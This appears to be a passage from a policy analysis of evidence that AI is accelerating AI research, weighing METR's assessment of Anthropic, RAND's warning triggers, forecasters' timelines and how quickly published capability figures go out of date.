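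On 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab may have changed in a few weeks, or his wording may have been looser than the safety report's. Both statements could also be true, because AI might be doing much of the work needed to keep progress at its old rate as new ideas get harder to find. The Institute for Progress had warned in August that even full automation might only maintain the pace of progress.

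The strongest evidence that AI has passed RAND's second trigger comes from METR's study of Anthropic. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

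If the rate of AI progress doubles, AI could be doing much more than half the work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If only software progress speeds up, it must more than double to double the total. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software.

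Her method can be extended to RAND's trigger. Let $g$ be the new rate of progress divided by the old one, and suppose that software and training compute used to contribute equally. Software progress must then run at $2g-1$ times its old rate, and labour at $(2g-1)^2$ times. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up that large is possible only if AI has taken over at least this share of the researchers' original work:

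$$1 - \frac{1}{(2g-1)^2}.$$

| Estimate of $g$ | Speed-up in researchers' labour | Minimum share automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.4 times | 31% |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | 3.2 times | 69% |
| 2 (main estimate) | 9 times | 89% |
| 2.9 (highest) | 23 times | 96% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic passes the halfway mark if $g$ is above about 1.2. The shares in the table are somewhat too high because they attribute the whole acceleration to AI, and a different model of research would give different numbers. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is consistent with the main estimate, but such reports can mislead, as METR's earlier trial with programmers showed.

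Whether AI has passed RAND's 50 per cent threshold therefore depends on the company and the measure. AI is above it at Anthropic on METR's main estimate, and above or below it at Google depending on whether one counts code or decisions. OpenAI's data don't show whether AI has passed it there. Sarma and colleagues wanted the threshold to prompt a revision of assumptions, which takes little effort, so officials have enough evidence to begin one.

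### What AI still does badly

The sceptics' argument that open-ended research would remain difficult for AI has held up better than their claims about the limits of language models. In one of its newer tests, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised.

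Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this limit may not last. For now, it partly supports the Institute for Progress's warning in August that skills learned on problems with checkable answers might not transfer to messier work.

### Did the warning signs work?

RAND's two triggers concerned the right developments, but they depend on someone noticing those developments in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but outsiders learned of the possible crossing almost four months later, and only because Anthropic had given METR access.

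Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI-driven progress, set at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The company meets it if it either observes or expects such progress. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Even with a written definition and the company's own records, people disagreed about whether progress had already reached that rate or was about to.

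Sarma and colleagues thought AI laboratories were best placed to track how far AI was automating their research, but might not want to share the results where competitors could see them. OpenAI and Google have since published more than this prediction would suggest. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Officials who read METR's conclusion therefore cannot check most of the reasons for it.

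### Was progress "steady"?

CNAS opened its August report on AGI and the superpowers by saying that AI systems "continue to progress at a steady pace". This was a defensible description of public models at the time. The Institute for Progress reported that month that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the steady view, but accepted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public data could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Anthropic's unreleased models made that account much harder to believe.

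Evidence from a longer period also counts against "steady". Epoch AI separately found acceleration on three measures of capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Both Epoch findings can be right if progress sped up once and then stayed at the higher rate. The time horizons METR measures doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, and now double in about half that time.

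CNAS's main argument is largely unaffected, because Jacob Stokes assumed AGI in order to study its consequences. The Institute for Progress is affected more, because it used a doubling every seven months, the long-run average that METR (2026) published in January. At that rate, models would need 11 months to go from 27 hours to 80. At the November rate they need fewer than six, so a safeguard that takes eight months to build would be ready in time at the first rate but late at the second.

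### How far apart are the forecasters?

New measurements have not brought forecasters closer to agreement. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

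The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median dates of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks about 20 years before the panel's median dates. This is a harder milestone, since a system that reached it would almost certainly meet the panel's standard too.

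The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some members might give earlier dates now, though others might reasonably wait for better evidence. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra and Mowshowitz responded to METR's assessment of the same company, and Cotra had comments from two *AI 2027* authors. An official who read all three would see several interpretations of largely the same redacted evidence.

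Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took that evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, though the shortage could still slow progress later.

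### How old is the evidence when a report appears?

CNAS cites Stanford's *AI Index 2025*, published in April 2025, for its phrase "steady pace", so the evidence was at least 16 months old when officials could first read CNAS's report. The large expert survey in RAND's March 2026 forecasting review dated from 2023, so its answers were more than two years old.

If a capability doubles every $T$ months, then during a delay of $d$ months it grows by a factor of

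$$2^{d/T}.$$

Over a 16-month delay, time horizons would grow about 5-fold if they double every seven months and about 22-fold if they double every 3.6 months. A description of what AI can do may therefore be badly out of date when an institute publishes it, even if it was accurate when its source appeared.

RAND was not responsible for most of the survey's delay, since the survey did not appear in a journal until October 2025. RAND's review also used METR results from December, which were only three months old. The Institute for Progress included benchmark data from the month it published. But a recent publication can still report an average over many years, as with the institute's seven-month doubling time, so newer sources don't solve the whole problem.

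Some delay is also useful. RAND's researchers, for example, needed time to check the draft written by language models. The arguments in these reports also go out of date more slowly than the measurements. Stokes's point that a country must put AGI to use before gaining power from it doesn't depend on the latest benchmark.

Sarma and colleagues warned that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s, and recommended tracking several indicators in real time. Institutes could apply this advice to their own reports by keeping measurements on a separate page that they update, and by printing the date and doubling time beside each figure. An aide who read METR's 27-hour figure in May 2027, six months after publication, could then calculate that it would be about 86 hours if the trend had held.
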